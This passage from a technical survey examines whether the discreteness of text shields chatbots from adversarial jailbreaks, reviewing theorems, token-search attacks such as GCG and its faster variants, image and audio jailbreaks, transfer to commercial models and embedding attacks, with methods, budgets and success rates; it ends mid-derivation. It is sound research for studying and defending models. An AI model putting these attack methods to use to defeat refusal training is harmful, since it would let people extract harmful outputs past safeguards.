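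A request to repeat a text does not easily fit this kind of accounting. Suppose a user gives a chatbot 100 random tokens and adds a 10-token instruction to repeat them. If the model complies, 110 input tokens determine 100 output tokens, a ratio of 1.1 input bits per output bit, and the user needs no gradients or search. At Fort's ratio of 8.3, those 110 tokens would control only about 13 output tokens.

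This comes close to the counting limit but doesn't break it, since the random output is no longer than the input. So 8.3 can't be a general law about token inputs. It is what one search needed on a model not trained to follow instructions. Chatbot developers deliberately train models so that much less input is enough to control the output, then rely on further training to make the models refuse some uses of that control, so a shortage of input bits doesn't protect these models.

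Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker learns nothing by making a model repeat a text, because the attacker must already know the text. They see more danger when a model outputs actions, such as a path for a drone, because an attacker may know exactly which path would cause a crash.

Even with text, an attacker who forces only the opening of a compliant reply, as Zou and colleagues did, can learn something new from the rest. The number of bits needed to force the opening does not limit how much useful content follows.

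### What existence theorems assume

Measurements cover particular models and targets, whereas a theorem might settle premise 1 for all of them. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that, for almost all settings of the weights, a standard transformer (the network design behind most language models) can produce any output vectors from some input vectors. The key step concerns one layer, which computes

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x.$$

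Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalization that keeps vectors within a fixed length, and $f$ is any continuous function. An input $x$ produces a desired output $y$ when $g(x) = y$, which can be rewritten as $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Because $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ is bounded, the right-hand side is also bounded, so it maps some large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point in place, and that point is the required input. If every layer can produce every output, so can a stack of layers. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by finding input vectors from which GPT-2 produced a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, long after the model was trained.

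Discreteness blocks this proof for text, because the proof needs a continuous ball of inputs and tokens are only scattered points in it. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore say that their theorems don't directly cover attacks through prompts. The counting argument also rules out a full equivalent of the theorems for text, since prompts of a fixed length can't produce every longer reply.

A theorem by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, does apply to text. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved component $\mathbb{P}_+$:

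$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Before any prompt, the bad component has weight $\alpha$, which may be tiny. A prompt $s$ changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. The new odds on the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

The attacker draws sentences from the bad component and uses them as the prompt. If each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by more than $\beta$ on average, the bad component eventually dominates. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt of

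$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, to within $\epsilon$ of the limit that defines the bad component.

Because the formula contains only the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, the prompt lengthens very slowly as bad behaviour becomes rarer. For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. These estimates would put the initial weight of the bad component between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, yet with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 the formula gives a prompt of only two to seven sentences. Generating $n$ replies and showing the best-behaved one adds $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt, or about 1.4 with 1,000 replies and $\beta$ at 5.

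The theorem's weak point is its assumption about the bad component. This component has to behave badly after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. That is a stronger condition than giving every bad reply some positive probability, which any language model does. A model that sometimes lapses and then recovers may have no such component. Carlini and colleagues saw such a lapse when a chatbot produced an abusive phrase, said it was joking and went back to being polite.

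Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. About three sentences from the copy were enough to turn the chat version of Llama 2 13B towards the bad behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted. They tested only disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. Training probably gives more attention to refusing dangerous requests, so the results may not hold for refusal.

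Premise 1 needs the opposite kind of theorem, one proving that some outputs are unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues proved one for a single self-attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The head's output is a weighted average over the attacker's tokens and the fixed text. If the fixed text alone pulls the output away from the desired direction by more than $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can compensate. Here $\gamma$ depends on the head's weights, the fixed text and the largest embedding the attacker may use.

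The limit grows in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. A chatbot also has many heads and layers, and its user cares about words, while many different output vectors can produce the same words. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular reply is unreachable for a whole model.

### Adversarial texts that attacks miss

Theory can't always settle whether an adversarial text exists, and failed attacks don't prove that none does. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could make chatbots produce toxic text using up to 30 adversarial tokens. ARCA searches over tokens directly, while GBDA uses gradient descent to adjust mixtures of tokens. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such text, neither succeeded in more than 8% of cases.

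To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew to be solvable. They added short token prefixes to Wikipedia passages, trying every possible prefix or, where there were too many, a random million. For each prefix, they recorded which token GPT-2 produced after the passage. Some passages nearly always led to the same token but occasionally, after an unusual prefix, led to a different one. They used this rare token as the target. About one prefix in a million produced it, and the brute-force search had already found at least one that did.

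Each attack then had to find any solution, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens depending on the case. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

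ARCA missed 89% of the solutions known to exist, so its failure to find an adversarial input is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the probability that a model has an adversarial input is initially put at 50%. If ARCA would find an existing input 11.1% of the time, its failure should lower that probability only to 47%. Extra tokens helped, but even with ten times as many, the better attack failed more than two thirds of the time.

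The test shows that the attacks were weak, but it doesn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable. The targets were harmless words, GPT-2 hadn't been trained to refuse anything, and Carlini and colleagues had selected the cases because solutions existed. They therefore only conjectured that a better text attack may be able to make an aligned model produce harmful output. Their reasons were that text attacks were missing solutions known to exist, and that attacks through images had already shown that some input embeddings lead to harmful output. The second reason is weaker, because such embeddings can exist even if no tokens have the same effect.

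The conjecture was right. Zou and colleagues' suffixes broke aligned chatbots later the same year, and stronger searches followed. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked three open chatbots, each without a defence and then with each of four deterministic defences. The attack got past refusal for all 50 harmful requests in 14 of the 15 combinations, and for 98% of them in the other. One of the defences was a perplexity filter. In 2023, Jain and colleagues' optimizer could not get past this kind of filter and break the model at the same time. Chen and colleagues counted any reply without refusal wording as a success, so some of the replies may have been useless. Even so, texts that defeat refusal exist for these models and requests, so premise 1 is false.

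Chen and colleagues also proved a limited version of premise 1. They studied safety detectors that judge randomly altered copies of a prompt and average the verdicts. The alterations often replace the attacker's tokens too, so changing a few tokens can shift the average only up to a calculable limit. This guarantees that no text within a certain number of token substitutions can reverse the averaged verdict. For a detector built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the guarantee covered 2.02 substitutions on average. For one built on Llama-3-8B, with an attacker who could change only a suffix, it covered 6.41.

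Chen and colleagues found that their attack failed more than 60% of the time against randomized defences, even with 20-token suffixes. They don't count this as robustness, because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless-looking one. They suspect that adversarial texts exist and that the randomness only keeps the search from finding them.

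## What images show about discreteness

Many chatbots now accept images and sound as well as text. Images are nearly continuous inputs, unlike text, so if attackers can use them to defeat a model's refusals with little effort, premise 4 fails for every model that accepts them. Images also allow an experiment that is impossible with text alone. A developer can pass an image to a model as real numbers or convert it into discrete codes first, and comparing attacks on the two designs shows how much harder discreteness makes the attack.

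### Images as continuous input

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues' text attacks succeeded against the chatbot Vicuna in at most 8% of cases. They also attacked open models that combine a language model with an image encoder. The encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and another layer maps these into the space of token embeddings. The language model processes the mapped vectors like tokens, even though they needn't match any in its vocabulary. Every step from pixel to output probability is differentiable, so an attacker can lower the token-forcing loss by projected gradient descent on the pixels.

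This attack started from random noise, took at most 500 steps, and succeeded in 100% of cases on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 connects an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights, so much the same language model resisted nearly all the text attacks but none of the image attacks.

The two tests differ in more than discreteness. The text attacks could change 30 tokens, while a 224-by-224 colour image gives an attack about 2,600 times as many bits to choose. The image attack also used a strong optimizer, projected gradient descent, whereas both text attacks had missed most of the solutions known to exist.

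Adding a new kind of input can also weaken refusals without any optimization. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models answered requests they had previously refused after being converted into speech models. So although the 2023 result shows that premise 4 was false for those four models, it doesn't show how much of the gap between 8% and 100% came from discreteness. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes discreteness and little else.

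### Discrete codes for pixels

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence for image classifiers, comes close to such an experiment. It replaces each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 with $l$ bits, where bit $k$ is one if $x > k/l$ and zero otherwise. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, which masks the gradient. The paper that introduced the defence also presented an attack that searched over the codes. Against this attack, the classifier still got 50% of small colour photographs right when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 (about eight brightness levels).

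Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced that figure to 0%. In their method, backward pass differentiable approximation, the attacker runs the classifier with the real encoding to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in the encoding's place. For thermometer encoding the smooth function is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\, 0\right),\, 1\right).$$

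Rounding each of these numbers up gives the real code. (Athalye and colleagues wrote that rounding down does so, but that would make every bit zero.) The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. But every step produces a real image, and the classifier processes that image's real code, so the result doesn't need to be rounded at the end.

The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30% with a stronger attack. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 47%, so the remaining robustness came from the training, and the discrete codes had reduced it. The classifier had trained only against the inventors' weak attack, which left it vulnerable to the stronger one.

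Breaking the encoding doesn't require the classifier's weights either. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) fed noisy copies of images to the protected classifier, recorded its raw score for each category, and trained an ordinary differentiable network to reproduce those scores. They then used gradient descent on this substitute to find small changes to images that also fooled the original classifier.

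Both attacks depend on two properties that text lacks. The attacker can change pixels gradually until a code changes, and the codes follow the order of brightness, so it is easy to write a smooth approximation of the encoding.

### Discrete image tokens in a language model

Chameleon, a model that Meta released in 2024, treats pictures more like text. A tokenizer network converts each picture into 1,024 vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry from a fixed list. These entries are the image tokens, which the model processes in one sequence with the text tokens. The attacker still controls the pixels, but the tokens have no simple order, unlike brightness levels.

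Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained small networks to imitate the replacement step smoothly. One network maps each vector directly to an embedding. The other assigns a probability to every token, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, a continuous relaxation. With either network, an attacker can compute gradients back to the pixels.

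One experiment optimized an image for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on how strange the image could look. It compared these images with 20-token text attacks optimized by greedy coordinate gradient. Without an attack, 2.5% of the requests produced a harmful answer.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Success with the substitute | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, token-mixture substitute | 71.3% | 47.5% |
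| Image, embedding substitute | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Text, greedy coordinate gradient | not needed | 63.8% |

The difference between 71.3% and 63.8% is only six requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. The image attack's advantage in computation is clearer. Successful attacks of both types took about 100 steps, but an image step needs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 tokens, while a text step tests more than 500 candidate strings of 20 tokens each. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, Rando and colleagues estimated 400,000 units of computation for a successful image attack and 1.06 million for a successful text attack, so the image attack took a little over a third as much. Their estimate leaves out the computation needed to train the substitutes, which an attacker has to do only once. It also leaves out the tokens of the request and the target, which the model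 has to process again for every candidate string, so the saving per attack may be larger.

The images were also harder to notice. The text attack raised the prompt's average perplexity and the images didn't, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to catch the text attack.

But these advantages depend on the substitute, and a deployed copy of Chameleon uses the real tokenizer. Restoring the real tokenizer cut the success rate from 71.3% to 47.5% for one set of images and from 70% to zero for the other, leaving both below the text attack. This drop is the strongest evidence from the image experiments that discreteness makes attacks harder, because the model, the requests and the images stayed the same.

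The fall probably overstates how much discreteness hinders the attack, however. Rando and colleagues used the substitute to compute both the model's output and the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had warned against this six years earlier, and found it many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using a substitute only for the gradient. Success with the real tokenizer also ranged from 0% to 47.5%, depending on how sharply the substitute favoured a single token.

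In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) applied Athalye and colleagues' advice to other models. They kept the real tokenizer when computing the output and ignored the replacement step when computing the gradient. The average accuracy of classifiers built on a tokenizer called UniTok fell from 84.1% to zero when the attack could change each pixel by up to two brightness levels out of 255. A language model that used the same tokenizer to answer questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0% under the same limit, and to 6.4% when the limit was four levels.

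Converting pictures to discrete tokens didn't make the model's input stable. In tests with another tokenizer, attacks that failed to change the final answer still changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens on average. An attacker with access to the tokenizer but not the language model could also make the model describe a different picture by shifting the original picture's vectors towards those of the other. Adversarial training of the tokenizer raised question-answering accuracy under the four-level attack to 40%, though accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 57.5%. As with thermometer encoding, nearly all the robustness came from training rather than from discrete codes. Most of these attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which is easier than overcoming a refusal, so they don't show what the same method would achieve on Chameleon.

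### Pictures and sound against newer models

Most open models still take images as continuous vectors, and image attacks on them still work. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma-3-12B. The same requests succeeded about 5% of the time when sent as plain text. Premise 4 was false in 2023 for an attacker who holds the weights of such a model, and it is still false in 2026.

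Zhang and colleagues also showed how continuity helps an attacker. They tested 21 images along the straight line between two adversarial images for Qwen3-VL-8B. Only 12 worked, and near the middle the loss reached 5.26, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% for the target. They then bent the line into a curve and adjusted its shape by gradient descent until the loss stayed below 0.0001 throughout. All 21 images along the curve worked. An attacker can take any number of new adversarial images from such a curve, so blocking known ones achieves little. Two text suffixes have no continuous path between them, so an attacker who wants a new one has to search again.

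Ordinary pixels can also have a small rounding gap. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimized a single image to work with many requests and found that saving it in an 8-bit format could break the attack. They solved this by adding random noise about as large as the rounding error at every optimization step, so the optimizer found images that still worked after rounding. This remedy does not work for tokens because they are too far apart.

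How image attacks compare with text attacks also depends heavily on the attacker's objective. When the image had to make Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision begin its response with one fixed opening, it succeeded in 20.5% of cases, below the 26.6% of a universal text suffix. When any of several openings would do, the rate rose to 93.4%. On the other three models, this more flexible attack succeeded in 65% to 87% of cases, against 24% to 40% for the text suffix.

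Speech models can be harder to attack through continuous inputs than through text. Krishnan and colleagues attacked four of them using projected gradient descent on a sound recording, greedy coordinate gradient on text, and both together. Attacks on sound alone were consistently less effective than attacks on text alone. A 16-token suffix succeeded in 59% of cases on Qwen2.5 Omni and 90.9% on Qwen2 Audio. The text search also reduced the loss faster, levelling off after a few hundred steps.

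The comparison gives the text attack one advantage, because Krishnan and colleagues allowed each sound sample to change only very slightly but let the suffix contain almost any tokens. They suspect that the speech encoder also dampens small changes to the sound. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, a gradient attack on sound succeeded in 87% of cases on Qwen3-Omni. It still succeeded in 86% when each step used the gradient for only a quarter of the recording's audio tokens, though that quarter could change from one step to the next.

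Some speech models turn sound into discrete tokens, as Chameleon does with images. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) presents an attack on one of them, SpeechGPT, that searches greedily over the audio tokens and then converts the result back into sound. An attacker can therefore target a model that makes its input discrete without using gradients on the original signal.

Attacks that combine text and sound can succeed where attacks through either input alone fail. On Gemma 3N, a text suffix four times as long as the one used on the Qwen models succeeded only 3% of the time, and sound alone had little effect. Krishnan and colleagues' joint attack got past the model's refusals when it used longer recordings. Across the four models, joint attacks succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks through one input, so a developer who tests text and sound separately can badly overestimate a model's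 robustness.

### Moving an attack to another model

Nearly all these results assume white-box access. An attacker who wants to use an image against a closed model usually has to optimize it on an open one and hope that it transfers. In 2024 such transfers mostly failed. Images that Rando and colleagues optimized on Chameleon-7B never worked on the larger Chameleon-30B, and they raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 only from 8.8% to 10.0%. Text optimized on Chameleon-7B raised it to 41.3%.

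*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a network converts an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network can compute the same function with rotated internal vectors if its $w$ is rotated to match. Any change to $x$ then affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation that maps the second network's internal vectors to the first's. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the best attack's effect on the second network is only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and half the time the output changes in the wrong direction.

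Gupta and colleagues argue that language models share text as an input, while an image passes through an adapter that differs from model to model and so acts more like a change to internal vectors. Their experiments support this. Text suffixes that they optimized on two vision-language models worked up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models and never on others. Optimized embeddings rarely worked on independently trained models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, whose internal vectors stayed closely aligned after fine-tuning.

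If this explanation is right, discreteness also helps attackers in one way. Every model has to accept the same text, so an attacker can reuse a string found on one model against another, while an attack through continuous vectors tends to work only on the model it was optimized on. A closed model that accepts both text and images is then hard to attack through text because the search takes a lot of computation, and through images because attacks found on other models don't transfer.

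The second obstacle has weakened since 2024. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes earlier failures to overfitting to one open model. To reduce overfitting, it makes the image withstand transformations and rewards replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows errors of perception rather than failures to refuse harmful requests. In its examples, altered images led GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to misdescribe what a picture showed, for instance by mistaking a panda for a dog.

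The clearest evidence on refusals comes from Zhang and colleagues' *Jailbreak Connectivity*. Images that they optimized on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 41.9% of cases on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simpler method, writing the request into the picture, succeeded in 17.3% and 19.7%. The optimized attacks weren't pure transfers, because the optimization was guided by small classifiers trained to predict whether the target model would refuse and whether its answer would be harmful. The averages also include fairly mild categories, such as financial advice and legal opinions, which were among the three most successful on GPT-5.6. Even so, access to outputs was enough for image attacks to succeed on commercial models at a substantial rate.

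An attacker can also optimize an image without gradients. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) applies such a method to three open models. The method shifts all the pixels slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses to estimate which way to move. This works because small changes in pixels usually cause small changes in the loss, which isn't true of token swaps.

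### Access to the embeddings

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can supply embeddings directly, without using tokens or images. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes the basic attack, in which the attacker optimizes several input embeddings at once by gradient descent, with no limit on how far they move and no need to round them to tokens. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports that very small changes to the embeddings of high-risk words are enough to undo safety training, and warns that platforms distributing open models overlook this kind of attack.

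This bypasses discreteness completely, but only people who control how the model runs can do it, and they could also retrain the model or edit its internal vectors. Rando and colleagues found a direction in Chameleon's internal vectors associated with refusal and subtracted it while the model was running. The model then gave harmful answers to 81.3% of requests they hadn't used to find the direction, compared with 72.5% for their best single image. A person typing into a hosted chatbot can do none of these things and still has to find tokens that work, or an image or recording if the chatbot accepts them.

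## Searching over tokens with gradients

An attacker who can only send text has to find actual tokens, but one who also has the model's weights can use gradients to search for them. In coordinate search, the input always consists of real tokens, and the attacker uses the gradient to help choose which token to swap next. In continuous relaxation, the attacker replaces each token with an adjustable mixture of tokens, runs gradient descent on the mixtures and converts the result back into text. Premises 2 and 3 depend largely on how much computation these two methods need.

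### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, derived the estimate that lets one gradient predict the effect of every possible swap. Let $x$ be the one-hot vector at one position and $J(x)$ the loss as a function of it. The network can compute $J$ for any vector of real numbers, so the gradient exists even though only one-hot vectors stand for tokens. Replacing token $a$ by token $b$ adds a vector $v$ that has −1 in place $a$, +1 in place $b$ and zeros elsewhere. A first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near $x$, then gives

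$$J(x+v) - J(x) \approx \nabla J \cdot v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}.$$

The embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector, so the right-hand side equals the dot product $\langle g, e_b - e_a \rangle$, where $g$ is again the gradient with respect to the embedding.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this against a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. Their attack changed 4.18% of an article's characters on average, and on more than 90% of articles it could make the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. They also attacked a film review classifier that reads whole words, allowing only replacements likely to preserve the meaning. One or two swaps caused a wrong answer on just 2% of the reviews. Someone attacking a chatbot with a suffix doesn't face that restriction, because the suffix needn't mean anything.

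The estimate would be exact if the loss were linear. For a smooth, curved loss, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two embeddings, and token embeddings are far apart. For example, suppose embeddings have one dimension, the loss at embedding $z$ is $(z-1)^2$, and the current token is at $z = 0$. The loss there is 1 and the slope is −2, so the predicted change in loss from switching to a token at $z$ is $-2z$.

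| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Q | 3 | −6 | +3 |
| R | −0.5 | +1 | +1.25 |

The gradient ranks Q first, although Q is the worst of the three tokens. The gradient's direction is right, but Q lies so far along it that moving there overshoots the minimum. The gradient's prediction for R, the closest token, is nearly right.

*Faster-GCG* reports almost no agreement, in real models, between the predicted order of the gradient's top-rated tokens and the order of their actual effects (0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). This measurement covers only tokens that had already made the shortlist, so the gradient may still be good at separating a few hundred promising tokens from tens of thousands of poor ones, even though it can't pick the best of the few hundred.

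### Greedy coordinate gradient

An attacker can compensate for the unreliable ranking by testing the shortlisted tokens. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) did this in *AutoPrompt* to study what language models had already learned, searching for tokens that would make a model perform a task without further training. Their method picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for it, runs the model on each and keeps the best. With the tokens it found, a 2019 model called RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

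Zou and colleagues turned this into greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023. Each step starts with one gradient computation, which covers all 20 positions of the suffix. For each position, the attack shortlists the 256 tokens with the best predicted effect, making 5,120 possible swaps. It draws a random sample $\mathcal{B}$ of 512 of them, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the exact token-forcing loss, and makes the swap with the lowest:

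$$(i^*, b^*) = \arg\min_{(i,b) \in \mathcal{B}} \mathcal{L}\left(\mathbf{x}^{(i \to b)}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(i \to b)}$ is the current suffix with token $b$ at position $i$. The attack makes the best swap in the sample even when that swap raises the loss, so it can move on from a suffix that no single swap improves.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps. GCG tests 512 of them per step, or one in 1,250. Over 500 steps this comes to 256,000 evaluations, about half the number that Jain and colleagues counted for the attack they studied. *Faster-GCG* reports a running time of 49 minutes for one request on Llama-2-7B, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023. The gradient ranks swaps poorly, but it still makes the search practical, because testing every swap at every step would take 320 million evaluations, or about six weeks at the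 same speed.

GCG also did much better than its predecessor, AutoPrompt, with the same number of evaluations. When the model had to output one exact string, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing any tokens, while GCG tests tokens at many positions and keeps the best change. If the token at AutoPrompt's chosen position is already good, most of that step's evaluations are probably wasted.

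When any attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as success, GCG reached 99% on Vicuna but only 56% on Llama-2. Zou and colleagues also optimized a single suffix for 25 requests at once by summing their gradients and losses. On Llama-2, this suffix worked for 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, a higher rate than for suffixes made for one request each. The search takes at most 6.4 million evaluations, or about 76,000 for each of those 84 successes, and this number falls as the attacker reuses the suffix successfully on more requests.

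These suffixes also worked on commercial models of the time. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Success on models not used in the search peaked partway through and then declined while the loss was still falling, so searching for too long can make a suffix transfer less well.

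### What later versions saved

All of those chatbots are now obsolete, but GCG still works on newer open models and needs less computation than its inventors used. The 2026 revision of *Faster-GCG* repeats the original attack on Llama-2 with 64 candidates per step instead of 512. This cut the running time from 49 minutes to 7, while the success rate fell only from 65.5% to 58.2%. These rates average the harmfulness scores of two judge models, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 figures.

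*Faster-GCG* then makes three changes. The most important one adds a penalty to each token's predicted effect, in proportion to its distance from the current token:

$$\hat{G}_b = \langle g, e_b \rangle + \lambda\, \| e_b - e_a \|.$$

In the example with P, Q and R, a penalty of 3 per unit of distance gives scores of 1, 3 and 2.5, which puts them in the correct order. In real models, the penalty raised the agreement between predicted and actual rankings from 0.044 to 0.285. The attack also samples highly ranked tokens more often and records tested suffixes so that it never tests one twice, whereas about 6% of ordinary GCG's evaluations are repeats.

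With all three changes, 32,000 evaluations gave a success rate of 66.0%, slightly above what GCG achieved with 256,000. But without the record of tested suffixes, the other two changes lowered the success rate to 42.2%, well below that of ordinary GCG, probably because a search that favours the top of its list keeps returning to the same suffixes.

Another variant uses a small draft model to screen the candidates, which cut the time for the full 512 from 49 minutes to 12 but lowered success to 56.8%. I-GCG, from 2025, starts with a suffix that already works on easier requests and changes the target. It succeeded 89.6% of the time on Llama-2, compared with 58.2% for GCG at the same budget. But it did worse than ordinary GCG on each of the four newer models in the comparison, so its gains on Llama-2 may mostly reflect weaknesses specific to that model.

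Newer models aren't necessarily harder to attack either. With 32,000 evaluations, ordinary GCG succeeded 77.9% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B, which came out in February 2026, and a version of *Faster-GCG* with a 40-token string succeeded 88.7% of the time. These results count against premise 3, that attacks will keep requiring a lot of compute, because the attacks used an eighth of the original evaluations and succeeded more often on a model nearly three years newer than Llama-2-7B. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3.5-4B is also the smaller model.

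### Mixtures of tokens

GCG computes a gradient for the whole suffix and then changes one token. Continuous relaxation lets gradient descent adjust every position at every step. The attacker represents each position by a point $\pi$ in the probability simplex,

$$\Delta = \left\{ \pi \in \mathbb{R}^{|\mathcal{V}|} : \pi_j \ge 0,\ \sum_j \pi_j = 1 \right\},$$

which gives every token in the vocabulary a weight. With three tokens the simplex is a triangle. Its corners are the one-hot vectors, and every other point is a mixture. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, $e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j e_j$.

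Gradient descent on mixtures works well until the attacker has to turn them back into text. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a suffix with two positions. Let $p$ and $q$ be the weights on B at the two positions, and let the loss be

$$L(p,q) = 5\,(p + q - 1.2)^2.$$

Gradient descent starting from an equal mixture of A and B at each position ends at $p = q = 0.6$, where the loss is zero and the model is certain to produce the target. Rounding each position to its heavier token gives BB, which raises $p + q$ to 2 and the loss to 3.2, and lowers the target's probability to only 4%. Rounding misses the suffix AB, which has a loss of 0.2 and gives the target a probability of 82%. Coordinate search would find AB easily, because it is one swap away from AA.

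The rounding gap appears because the relaxed problem has solutions that the real one lacks, and the loss does not push gradient descent towards a corner. In this example, rounding even produces a worse suffix than the best one available to the attacker.

### Why the early relaxations failed

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, tried to keep the mixtures close to real tokens by sampling them. Their attack, GBDA, gives each token an adjustable score $w_j$, adds random noise $\eta_j$ from a Gumbel distribution, and forms the mixture

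$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp\left((w_j + \eta_j)/T\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((w_k + \eta_k)/T\right)}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the model processes something close to real text. The formula is still smooth, which lets gradient descent adjust the scores. The attacker then draws actual tokens according to the scores and tests the resulting texts until one works.

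GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 3.5% while keeping the altered articles similar in meaning to the originals. Texts drawn from a search on GPT-2 also lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy, to 8.8%, with about 107 queries per article.

GBDA was less effective against chatbots. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it never got a model to produce an exact target string, and it got Vicuna to comply with 4% of harmful requests and Llama-2 with none. Attacking a chatbot this way is harder because the token-forcing loss requires a particular sequence of tokens, while a classifier only has to give some wrong answer. But GBDA also has two weaknesses.

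Each sampled mixture may be close to a single token while the underlying scores stay spread over many. Successive samples are then different texts, and a low average loss doesn't mean that any one of them works well. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sampling does nothing to concentrate the scores.

The other weakness comes from turning scores into weights with an exponential formula, the softmax. Leaving out the noise and setting $T$ to 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is

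$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \pi_k \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_k} - \sum_j \pi_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_j} \right).$$

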